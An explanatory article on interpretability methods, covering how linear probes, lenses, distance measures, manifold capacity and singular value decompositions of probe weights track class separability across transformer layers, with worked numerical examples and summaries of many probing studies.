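# How class labels become linearly separable across the layers of a transformer, and why the separation can weaken near the output

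## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly separable inside a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's language models. It turns a text into vectors (long lists of numbers), changes those vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next word. To find out what information the vectors contain, researchers label the input texts, for example as joyful or angry, or as true or false, and check at each layer whether a flat boundary can divide the vectors of one class from those of another. The more accurately such a boundary divides the classes, the more linearly separable they are. In many language models, the classes are mixed together in the early layers, separate in the middle-to-late layers, and in some cases become slightly less separable just before the output.

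### One sentence on its way through the model

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) traces the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding replaces each token with a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. From then on, each position in the text has its own vector, and the vector after a given layer is that position's hidden state.

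Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every position it can draw on and mixes their contents by weight, which is how "Japan" can affect the vector at "of", four words later. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. GPT-2, like most of its successors, is a decoder-only model, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

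Neither block replaces the hidden state *h*. Each adds to it:

*a* = *h* + Attention(norm(*h*))

next *h* = *a* + MLP(norm(*a*))

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. What one block adds therefore stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. So if two classes become less separable near the output, a late block has subtracted the separation or added something that obscures it, or normalisation has altered it.

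After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, then turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt about Japan, "Tokyo" gets the highest probability.

Intermediate hidden states have the same length as the last one, so nothing prevents a researcher from sending one of them straight to the exit:

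logit lens(*h*) = unembedding × norm(*h*)

This shortcut, which dates from 2020, gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Using it, Katz and Belinkov saw a single attention block raise the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. Of the two attention heads with the largest outputs in that block, one corresponded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other to "cities".

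The logit lens works well on GPT-2 but badly on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Different layers can represent the same thing along different directions, and the unembedding fits only the directions used by the last layer. The paper's tuned lens addresses this by training one matrix and one offset per layer to translate a hidden state into the form the last layer uses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B, an open model. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of those early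 predictions.

Both lenses give information only about tokens, though. A sentence can be angry or false without implying any particular next word, so researchers need a separate classifier to detect properties like these.

### Flat boundaries

A categorical label assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the class from a hidden state by the simplest useful formula:

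class scores = *Wh* + *b*

For each class, *W* has one row of weights and *b* has one number. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Researchers fit *W* and *b* to labelled examples and leave the transformer's own weights frozen.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and the classes were joy and anger. Let the joy row of *W* be (1, 0) with an offset of −1, and the anger row (−1, 0) with an offset of +1. A hidden state at (3, 2) then scores 2 for joy and −2 for anger, while one at (0, 2) scores −1 for joy and 1 for anger. The scores tie wherever the first number equals 1, so the boundary is a vertical line. If the hidden states of all joyful sentences lie to its right and those of all angry sentences lie to its left, the classes are perfectly separable. With three numbers the boundary would be a plane, and with thousands it would be a hyperplane, the flat equivalent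 in higher dimensions.

Real classes usually overlap, so separability is a matter of degree. Suppose two round clouds have the same number of points and each has a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are 4 apart, the best line classifies about 98% of the points correctly. If the centres are 1 apart, that falls to 69%. Halving the spread of both clouds helps as much as doubling the distance between them, because the accuracy depends only on the ratio of distance to spread.

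Two classes can also fail to be linearly separable even though a simple nonlinear rule separates them. If joy examples lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and anger examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two classes, but the product of the coordinates is positive for joy and negative for anger. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a layer that contains all the information needed to identify the label.

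Processing can't create information about a label that the input didn't contain, so a deep layer as a whole never holds more of it than the input did. Layers can still make the label more linearly separable by rearranging the representations so that a linear boundary separates the classes better. In a transformer, the hidden state at a single position can also gain information about the label that it lacked a layer earlier, because attention can bring it in from elsewhere in the text.

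### How to make a layer profile

A layer profile is a curve of probe performance against depth. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured one for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The inputs were 444 programming tasks, and the label was whether the model's first attempt at the code would pass its tests. For each task, Di Cicco saved every layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Di Cicco then fitted a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the remaining 20%, over 50 random splits.

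The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random passing task above a random failing one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It peaked at 0.878 at layer 30 and was 0.873 at layer 36. Researchers often compare models of different sizes by relative depth, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 30 of 36 has a relative depth of 0.83.

With 444 points in 2,560 dimensions, some flat boundary will fit almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so a probe must be tested on inputs it wasn't trained on. Even then, it may score well by memorising words, because the same words can appear in both the training and test data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) control for this by training a second probe on labels assigned at random to each word type and subtracting its score from the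 first probe's.

Neither precaution helps if the label is correlated with something else. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. Removing its linear effect from the hidden states cut the probe's overall result from 0.881 to 0.842, which still leaves a good deal of signal. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a much worse case. The accuracy of probes for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at about 80% of the model's depth, but the format of the tasks accounted for the entire rise.

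A dip at the last point of the curve could also come solely from how the hidden states were collected. Many researchers use Hugging Face's transformers library. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, the library returns every layer's state before normalisation except the last, which it returns after the final normalisation. The last point therefore measures a different kind of vector from the others.

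### Which token to read

A sentence of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at every layer, but a probe takes one vector as input. Researchers usually use the last token's hidden state, because it is the only one that can contain information from the full input. Others use the hidden state of the word that carries the label, or average the hidden states over all tokens.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) show that class separation can depend on which token's hidden state is examined. They studied short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" in LLaMA-2-13B. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the closing full stop formed visibly separate groups for true and false statements. One token earlier, at the last word, the hidden states were sometimes grouped by that word instead, so statements ending in "China" sat together whether or not they were true.

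The full stop is not a safe default either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model is not guaranteed to carry the signal to the end of the sentence, and results on longer texts support this. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether Mistral-7B-Instruct had answered trivia questions correctly. The AUC was 0.71 at the last token the model generated and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself (the "Hartford" in a long reply about Connecticut's capital). This gap of 0.14 is much larger than the drop of 0.005 at the end of Di Cicco's profile.

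Averaging over tokens makes little difference for some labels. In the three models tested in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), it changed the AUC for sentiment by only 0.006 to 0.015, and no difference was statistically significant. But for a model's preferences between tasks, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that averaging over the task's tokens was clearly worse than reading the token that closes the user's turn in Gemma-3-27B.

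In a conversation, the position where a concept is measured can even change what the label refers to. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at two positions, using prompts where a fitting reply would differ in mood from the user's message. Measurements at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply (r = 0.11). Measurements at the colon also predicted the reply's emotion better (r = 0.87, against 0.59 at the end of the user's message). "The emotion of this text" can therefore mean at least two labels, the user's emotion and the reply's, and we can infer little about one from a profile of the other.

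### Why anyone expected a steady rise

The idea that separability should grow all the way to the output comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put probes throughout ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe on raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block they measured and 31% after the sixteenth and last, rising only once along the way, from 76% to 77%. The error also fell almost steadily through a second network, Inception v3, where they gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen features because some layers had hundreds of thousands.

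In Alain and Bengio's explanation, training pushes the last layer directly towards linear separability because the final step of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier over the same 1,000 classes. Any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This is a good reason to expect the last layer to be the most separable, but it explains less well why separability rises so smoothly from layer to layer, and they admitted that this smoothness surprised them.

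In later work on language models, Di Cicco cites this finding as the reason for saving only layers 29 to 36. Di Cicco finds the peak at layer 30 and suggests that the last layers shift from representing general meaning to predicting the next token. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. The drop after the peak is also smaller than the ±0.008 margin on the study's main result, and a flat line would fit those eight layers about as well.

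Still, the suggestion reveals a gap in the analogy. The probes on ResNet-50 predicted the same labels the network was trained on, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. Its unembedding is also a linear classifier, with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so the argument from image networks does apply, but to tokens, where it holds up fairly well. Belrose and colleagues found that predictions decoded with the tuned lens tended to improve with each successive layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found that in small left-to-right language models, information about the next token increased with depth while information about the current token decreased.

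That argument doesn't apply to labels such as joy, anger or truth. The token after an angry review may well be a line break, and the same token may follow a happy one. Training rewards the last layer for predicting the line break, but doesn't directly reward it for representing the mood. Yet probes separate moods and truth values well in the deep layers of models that were never trained on either label. We therefore need to explain why learning to predict tokens separates these classes, and whether the same training then reduces the separation in the layers nearest the output.

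## How is class separation measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The same hidden states can produce a flat curve across layers under one measure of class separation and a falling curve under another. This usually happens because the hidden states vary in ways unrelated to the label. A probe can learn to ignore that variation, but most measures based on distances between points include all of it.

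### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a probe classifies correctly. AUROC (the AUC in Di Cicco's profile) depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but it could make the probe label every example positive, which would reduce accuracy to 50% on two balanced classes. A high AUROC with a low accuracy therefore points to a misplaced boundary rather than overlapping classes.

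Neither score measures how far the points lie from the boundary. If two round clouds have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 6 apart, the best boundary is already 99.9% accurate, so moving the centres to 12 apart can add only a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy reached this ceiling in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which tracked 164 concepts through a model's training. The probes' median accuracy rose from 0.653 on the untrained network to 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and barely changed after that, so accuracy could no longer be used to rank concepts, layers or checkpoints. The probes' median margin, a continuous measure of how far apart they set the classes, kept changing, rising from 13.8 to 16.5 and then falling to 14.8.

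When there are many classes, overall accuracy can also be high while some pairs remain mixed. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes on 28 emotion labels in seven open models, and warns that the probes' overall scores don't show whether fear is separable from nervousness.

### Measures built on variance and distance

Other measures need no classifier. The Fisher ratio compares the spread of the class means with the spread of the points around them. In the form that *Emotion2Skill* (2026) uses to compare layers, it is:

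Fisher ratio = tr(*S*_B) ÷ tr(*S*_W)

*S*_B is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean, and *S*_W is the covariance matrix of the points around their own class means. The trace, tr, adds up the variances along all the coordinates.

The name is a little misleading. The statistician Ronald Fisher's own criterion, from 1936, looks for the single direction *v* along which the classes separate best:

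Fisher's criterion = largest value, over all directions *v*, of (*v*ᵀ*S*_B*v*) ÷ (*v*ᵀ*S*_W*v*)

The trace version adds up the spread in all directions before dividing, so it doesn't isolate a direction that separates the classes well. *Emotion2Skill* shows that the trace version tracks separability if the points of every class spread equally in all directions, a condition that hidden states rarely meet.

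For two classes, A and B, a close relative is the normalised centroid distance. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computes it at every layer of 35 models:

*S* = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ ÷ √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two classes, so *S* is the distance between the class means divided by the typical distance of a point from the mean of its class.

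Papers also scale these ratios differently. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) divides the squared distance between the means by the average variance per coordinate, summed over the two classes, while others use the total variance. Within one model, this changes every layer's value by the same factor, so the shape of the profile stays the same. But values from models with hidden states of different dimensions are no longer comparable.

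The silhouette score works with distances between individual points. For each point, *a* is its mean distance to the other points in its class and *b* is its mean distance to the points in the nearest other class:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

The overall silhouette score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters, near 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if points tend to lie closer to another class than to their own. It suits compact, rounded clusters, but two long parallel streaks can score low even though a straight line divides them perfectly.

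### A hundred irrelevant axes

Suppose two equally large classes have means 4 apart on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1. Then add 100 axes on which the classes don't differ, each with a standard deviation of 3. The best boundary uses only the first axis and is still 97.7% accurate, but the total within-class variance has grown from 1 to 1 + 100 × 9 = 901. The squared distance between the means is still 16, so its ratio to the variance is 16/901, or about 0.018. Doubling the standard deviation on the added axes to 6 cuts the ratio to 16/3,601, or about 0.004, but leaves the accuracy unchanged.

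| Measure | First axis alone | 100 more axes, SD 3 | 100 more axes, SD 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best boundary | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| AUROC of the best boundary | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fisher's criterion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared centroid distance ÷ total within-class variance | 16 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Henry's *S* | 4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Silhouette (approximate) | 0.69 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

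(The Fisher ratio in its trace form is a quarter of the fourth row, because each class mean lies 2 from the overall mean.)

A real probe would do somewhat worse than the table suggests, because it has to find the useful axis from a limited number of examples. Even so, if a late layer added a lot of variation unrelated to the label, the values in the bottom three rows would fall steeply, while a well-trained probe would lose little or nothing.

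Rescaling the coordinates helps only partly. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2019) proposes a distance-based score that first gives every coordinate the same overall variance. In the example, this step would make the ratio in the fourth row about 0.032 whether the irrelevant standard deviation was 3 or 6, but the hundred irrelevant axes would still far outweigh the useful one.

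Schilling and colleagues prefer distances to probes because a probe's accuracy depends on the trained classifier as well as the layer. This is a drawback only if we want to describe the layer's geometry for its own sake. If we want to know whether a linear readout could recover the label, training a linear classifier tests that directly.

The same mismatch occurs in trained networks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) trained on the same text, using their input embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999, labelled by last digit. The ten class means were more spread out in the LSTM, yet a linear probe on the LSTM did no better than chance, while the transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The LSTM's within-class variation was far larger in some directions than in others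 and obscured the differences between the digits. Fisher's criterion reflected this and was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM. The paper also proves that between-class variance can be arbitrarily large while the best linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance.

### The limits of the Concept Allocation Zone score

*S* is not Fisher's criterion, and two layers with the same *S* can differ in how accurately the best boundary would separate the classes. Hidden states are also known to have a few coordinates with very large variance, which can dominate the denominator of *S*. If the variance of one of these coordinates grew near the output, *S* would fall even if the classes were just as separable as before. Henry acknowledges most of these limitations.

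The standard correction for uneven variance, the Mahalanobis distance, requires inverting the covariance matrix. Henry used 250 pairs of texts per concept, so many of the models have more coordinates than there are examples, and the matrix has no inverse without further assumptions. By comparison, *S* is stable, takes little compute, and requires no training.

Henry's measurements use only the last token of each text, and he notes that a concept represented at another position could have a different profile. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the texts for the seven concepts, so the profiles reflect how that model portrays each concept. Its pairs for "moral valence" had opposite moral polarity, but they should have contrasted texts with and without moral content. A probe would separate such pairs easily, so high separability doesn't show that the label is correct.

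Testing *S* by intervention is also partly circular. In companion work, Henry deletes the direction between the two class means and measures how much the separation drops. Deleting that direction reduces the distance between the means to zero at that layer in any model, so only the part of the drop that persists to the final layer is informative.

### Personality labels: silhouette falls, probes hold

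Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found such a disagreement within one set of hidden states. They gave instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked which "Big Five" trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement belonged to. They saved the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer.

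Probe accuracy rose sharply by a relative depth of about 0.2 and stayed high to the end. The silhouette score was higher in the shallow-to-middle layers and then tended to fall, even though the prompt asked for the trait's name, the same label used to define the clusters.

The study is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. Harada and Hamada computed the silhouette after reducing each layer's hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to two with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. This reduction can destroy separation that a probe would find, so the fall may come from the hidden states, from UMAP or from both. The study also used only 60 statements, so a single one shifts probe accuracy by 1.7 points.

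The measures can also disagree in the other direction. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows in its input. Across 105 datasets with three or more classes, a linear probe could decode the classes well by layer 2 of 24. But the gap between each row's distances to the nearest and second-nearest class averages widened mostly near the output. TabPFN-3's output step compares rows by similarity, so its training directly rewards a wide gap.

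### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity comes from theoretical neuroscience, which calls the cloud of responses to one class a manifold. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, define it for *P* clouds in a space of *N* dimensions, with each whole cloud randomly labeled plus or minus. If *P*/*N* is small, a flat boundary can almost always divide the plus clouds from the minus clouds. The capacity is the critical value of *P*/*N* above which it almost never can.

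The capacity reaches its maximum of 2 when each class's cloud of points shrinks to a single point, and is only 2/*M* when each cloud consists of *M* randomly chosen, unrelated points. Because the value depends on the number of examples per class, Cohen and colleagues compare it with the capacity after shuffling examples between classes. In AlexNet, an image classifier, the capacity was at the random level for raw pixels and about ten times higher in the last layers.

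Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to two classes with their real labels:

capacity = 2 ÷ *N*\*

*N*\* is the number of dimensions a randomly chosen subspace needs before a flat boundary can separate the two classes within it. The calculation multiplies each hidden state by its label, +1 or −1, and forms the cone that these signed vectors span. It then projects random Gaussian vectors onto the cone and averages the squared lengths of the projections. It requires no training and has no settings to tune.

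A probe can find one useful direction among thousands of dimensions. A random subspace contains only part of that direction, along with some of the other variation, so the class difference must be large relative to that variation for the classes to be separable there. In this respect, capacity is more like the distance measures than like a probe.

Chun and colleagues measured capacity in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it worked through 256 nested true-or-false expressions, one operation at a time. The label was each operation's result, true or false. At layer 20, capacity for that label peaked just before the model wrote the result. It then dropped to near the random baseline, while linear probes stayed above 90% accurate throughout the next two operations. Capacity rose again, though less, when a later operation used the result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b,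 although gpt-oss-20b got every step right on only two-thirds of the expressions.

They interpret this as the difference between retention and readiness, meaning that the model still holds the old result but no longer keeps it in a form suited to computation. They suggest the model rotates the result out of the way. Rotation alone can't explain the drop, because rotating all the points together leaves capacity unchanged. The class difference must have shrunk relative to the other variation, or moved into directions where the other variation is larger. Either change could happen simply because the model had begun representing the next operation. "Readiness" is a reasonable hypothesis, but low capacity doesn't by itself show that later layers can't use the result. The drop also occurs across tokens as the model writes, rather than across layers, so it isn't an example of the late-layer decline.

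### Control tasks

A high probe accuracy also needs a baseline. The random word labels that Wang, Mallinar and colleagues used come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In that paper's control task, each word is assigned a part of speech at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

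They tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. A linear probe on its first layer identified the real part of speech 97.2% of the time and the arbitrary one 71.2% of the time, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe was slightly more accurate, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the arbitrary labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This gap in selectivity is a strong reason to prefer linear probes.

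Selectivity can rank two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. The linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps with both the real and the arbitrary labels. Accuracy may therefore fall from one layer to the next because the word is harder to identify, even though the information about the label is intact.

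*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. Its own method, which other tests had suggested was the most selective, scored 74.5% when parts of speech were assigned to words arbitrarily. Such labels are easier to learn when the hidden state identifies the word. This makes selectivity harder to compare across layers, because it can change when word identity becomes easier or harder to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. Labels that a probe can only memorise take many bits, even if it eventually predicts them well.

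For labels on whole sentences, the right control depends on the shortcut a probe might take. If no sentence appears twice, memorising sentences won't help on the test set, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found this at every layer of small networks trained on synthetic tasks. On a task about odd and even counts, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the true labels were at least 99.97% accurate.

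Passing such an easy control is weak evidence if the probe can use another shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. For a stricter control, the paper therefore shuffled the labels only among hidden states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

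Random labels don't reveal whether a probe relies on task format, so *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* trained a second probe to predict which dataset each task came from. It also removed the part of the hidden states that a linear model could predict from format features, then probed what remained. A probe that had relied only on format would then drop to chance accuracy.

### Which measure answers which question?

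A probe trained at a layer can test whether a linear readout could recover the label there, with its held-out accuracy or AUROC reported next to a suitable control. If the scores are all near 100%, the margin can still reveal changes in separation. Fisher's criterion also measures separation along the best available direction, if there are enough examples to estimate the covariance.

The Fisher ratio in its trace form, *S* and the silhouette instead measure how large the class difference is compared with everything else in the hidden state. They're the right measures for testing whether the classes form distinct clusters, as long as the distances are computed from the full hidden states and not from a two-dimensional plot. Manifold capacity, compared with its value for shuffled labels, shows how easily a readout confined to a few random dimensions could separate the classes.

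Studies of the late decline should therefore report probe accuracy alongside the distance measures. If both fall, the label has probably become harder to read. If *S* or the silhouette falls while the accuracy of a retrained probe holds steady below its ceiling, the last layers have more likely added other variation without making the label harder to read.

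## How do the singular vectors of a probe's weights produce a picture of the classes?

Plotting hidden states of 4,096 numbers each on a page requires choosing two directions and discarding the rest. The choice largely determines whether the classes look separate. One way to choose is to use the weights of a trained probe, which mark the directions that distinguish the classes. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weights ranks these directions by how strongly they affect the probe's output, and the top two become the axes of the plot.

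### From weights to axes

The method has four steps:

1. Fit a softmax probe for *C* classes to training examples at one layer. Its weight matrix *W* has one row per class.
2. Subtract the average row from every row.
3. Decompose the result: *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.
4. Plot each held-out hidden state *h* at the point (*v*₁·*h*, *v*₂·*h*), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the first two columns of *V*.

Subtracting the average row in step 2 doesn't change the probe's predictions. The average row adds the same number to every class's score, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so that number cancels out. After the subtraction, the rows sum to zero. Each row is then the negative of the sum of the others, so the rank of the matrix is at most *C* − 1. Two classes need one axis, three need two and seven need up to six. A flat plot therefore shows everything the probe uses for three classes,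 but it can leave out four axes for seven.

Step 3 rewrites the probe's formula as a sum with one term per axis:

class scores = σ₁(*v*₁·*h*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*h*)*u*₂ + … + *b*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1 in hidden-state space, at right angles to the others. Its partner *u* has one entry per class, showing whether that class's score rises or falls when a hidden state moves along *v*. The singular value σ gives the overall size of these changes.

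### Three classes, worked through

Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the probe's weight rows are (3, 0, 0), (−1.5, 1, 0) and (−1.5, −1, 0), with all offsets at zero. The rows already sum to zero, so step 2 changes nothing. The columns are at right angles to one another, so the singular vectors are simply the coordinate axes, and each squared singular value is the sum of the squares in a column:

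σ₁² = 3² + 1.5² + 1.5² = 13.5

σ₂² = 1² + 1² = 2

σ₃² = 0

The first axis accounts for 13.5/15.5, or 87%, of the total. One step to the right along it raises the score of class one by 3 and lowers the other two by 1.5 each, so it separates class one from the rest but doesn't separate classes two and three. The second axis separates those two, since one step up raises the score of class two by 1 and lowers that of class three by 1.

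A hidden state at (2, 1, 40) appears at (2, 1) in the plot. Its scores are 6, −2 and −4, so the probe assigns it to class one. Another at (−1, 2, −7) appears at (−1, 2). Its scores are −3, 3.5 and −0.5, so the probe assigns it to class two. The third coordinate affects neither the position in the plot nor the scores.

Adding 12 to the third entry of every row shifts all three scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. But without step 2, the squared singular values would be 432, 13.5 and 2, and the first axis would be the useless third coordinate, with 96.5% of the total. The plot would show that coordinate and the split between class one and the rest, but not the axis that separates classes two and three. Plain gradient descent from zero weights keeps the average row of a softmax probe at zero anyway, but other starting points and training methods may not, and subtracting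 the average does no harm.

The 87% is a share of the squared weights, not of the hidden states' variance or the probe's accuracy. If the hidden states had a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, the second would cause far more of the variation in scores (2 × 100 = 200, against 13.5 × 1). The scale of each coordinate matters for the same reason. Many researchers rescale every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 before they fit a probe. The weights then apply to the rescaled hidden states, so the plot has to use those too, unless each weight is first divided by its coordinate's standard deviation.

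### Fifty-five kinds of harm, one direction

When yes-or-no probes are trained separately, their average row is informative. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 such probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each probe was trained to distinguish ten prompts of its type from ten safe ones. The probes took the attention blocks' outputs at every token as input, because these gave slightly better results than the residual stream.

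They then stacked the 55 weight vectors and decomposed them without subtracting the average. To count the important directions, they used an effective rank:

effective rank = the smallest *m* for which (σ₁² + … + σ*ₘ*²) ÷ (sum of all σ²) ≥ 95%

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank.

The uncentred decomposition supports the narrower conclusion that the 55 probes largely share one direction. They all had the same kind of negative example, so they all needed a direction from safe to harmful, which corresponds to the 12s in the worked example. If the weight vectors are equally long, a 95% share means that a typical probe lies about 13 degrees from the shared direction. The remaining 5% contains whatever distinguishes scams from racial hate, and it could still be enough to separate them well. Subtracting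 the average row would show how many directions those differences span. Training a single 55-class probe would be better still, because none of the original probes had to tell one kind of harm from another.

The shared direction may also reflect features other than harm. The probes' mean accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind to 0.65 on other datasets, and the words with the highest scores included "say", "top" and "stopped". Any difference in style between the harmful and safe prompts would also have shifted all 55 probes in the same direction.

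An effective rank of 1 doesn't mean that only one direction holds the information. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a second probe on what was left, which was again highly accurate. The second set of weights was more spread out, and its effective rank was 1 in all layers only after they lowered the threshold to 84%. The exception at the second-to-last layer might reflect a weaker shared direction or just noisier weights, but it isn't a sign that harmful and safe prompts are harder to tell apart there.

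### How many directions does the probe need?

A more direct test keeps only the top few singular directions and measures how well the probe still works. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to image models. Its linear probes predicted each image patch's distance from the camera, with up to 256 distance bins in place of classes. The score was the share of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. A probe that read four layers at once scored 0.916 on DINOv2, 0.820 on iBOT and 0.603 on MAE, three models with different training objectives.

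Zhou and colleagues then projected the features onto the top *k* singular directions and passed them to the same probe without retraining it. With 32 directions, MAE recovered more than 98% of its full score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64 to do so. As controls, they used the same probe to test *k* random directions and all directions except the top *k*, and both scored below 0.18.

These controls are weaker than they look. Removing the top directions leaves a fixed probe with only its weakest weights, so it is almost bound to fail. And 32 random directions out of 4,096 retain less than 1% of a vector's squared length on average. The collapse shows that this probe depends on its top directions, but not that the remaining features contain no information about distance. Only a new probe could test that, and for harmfulness, Shah and colleagues found plenty of information in the remaining features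 with a second set of probes.

Random directions are a more demanding control when researchers remove directions from the model itself and observe how its behaviour changes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that removing a probe's directions from a small puzzle-solving model had about the same effect as removing random ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that in single layers of DINOv2, eight directions worked almost as well as the full probe up to layer 11 of 24. From about layer 12 the eight directions fell behind, although the full probe's score did not peak until layer 21. A plot with a fixed number of axes can therefore capture less and less of the signal in later layers, even as the whole signal gets easier to read.

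Researchers can test whether a direction reflects the labels or chance by comparing its singular value with those they get from shuffled labels. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B sums and products such as "23 × 17 =" and took the hidden states at the equals sign. The labels were quantities in the calculation, such as the units digit of the answer. They averaged the hidden states for each value of the label, subtracted the overall mean and took the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix, without training a classifier. They kept a direction only if its singular value exceeded 99% of those from 1,000 shuffles of the labels.

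At least one direction passed the test in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and label. Where any did, the median number of passing directions was nine and the maximum was 199, so a two-axis plot would usually leave most of them out. The test applies only to the class means, so the individual hidden states may still overlap a good deal.

### Other ways to choose the axes

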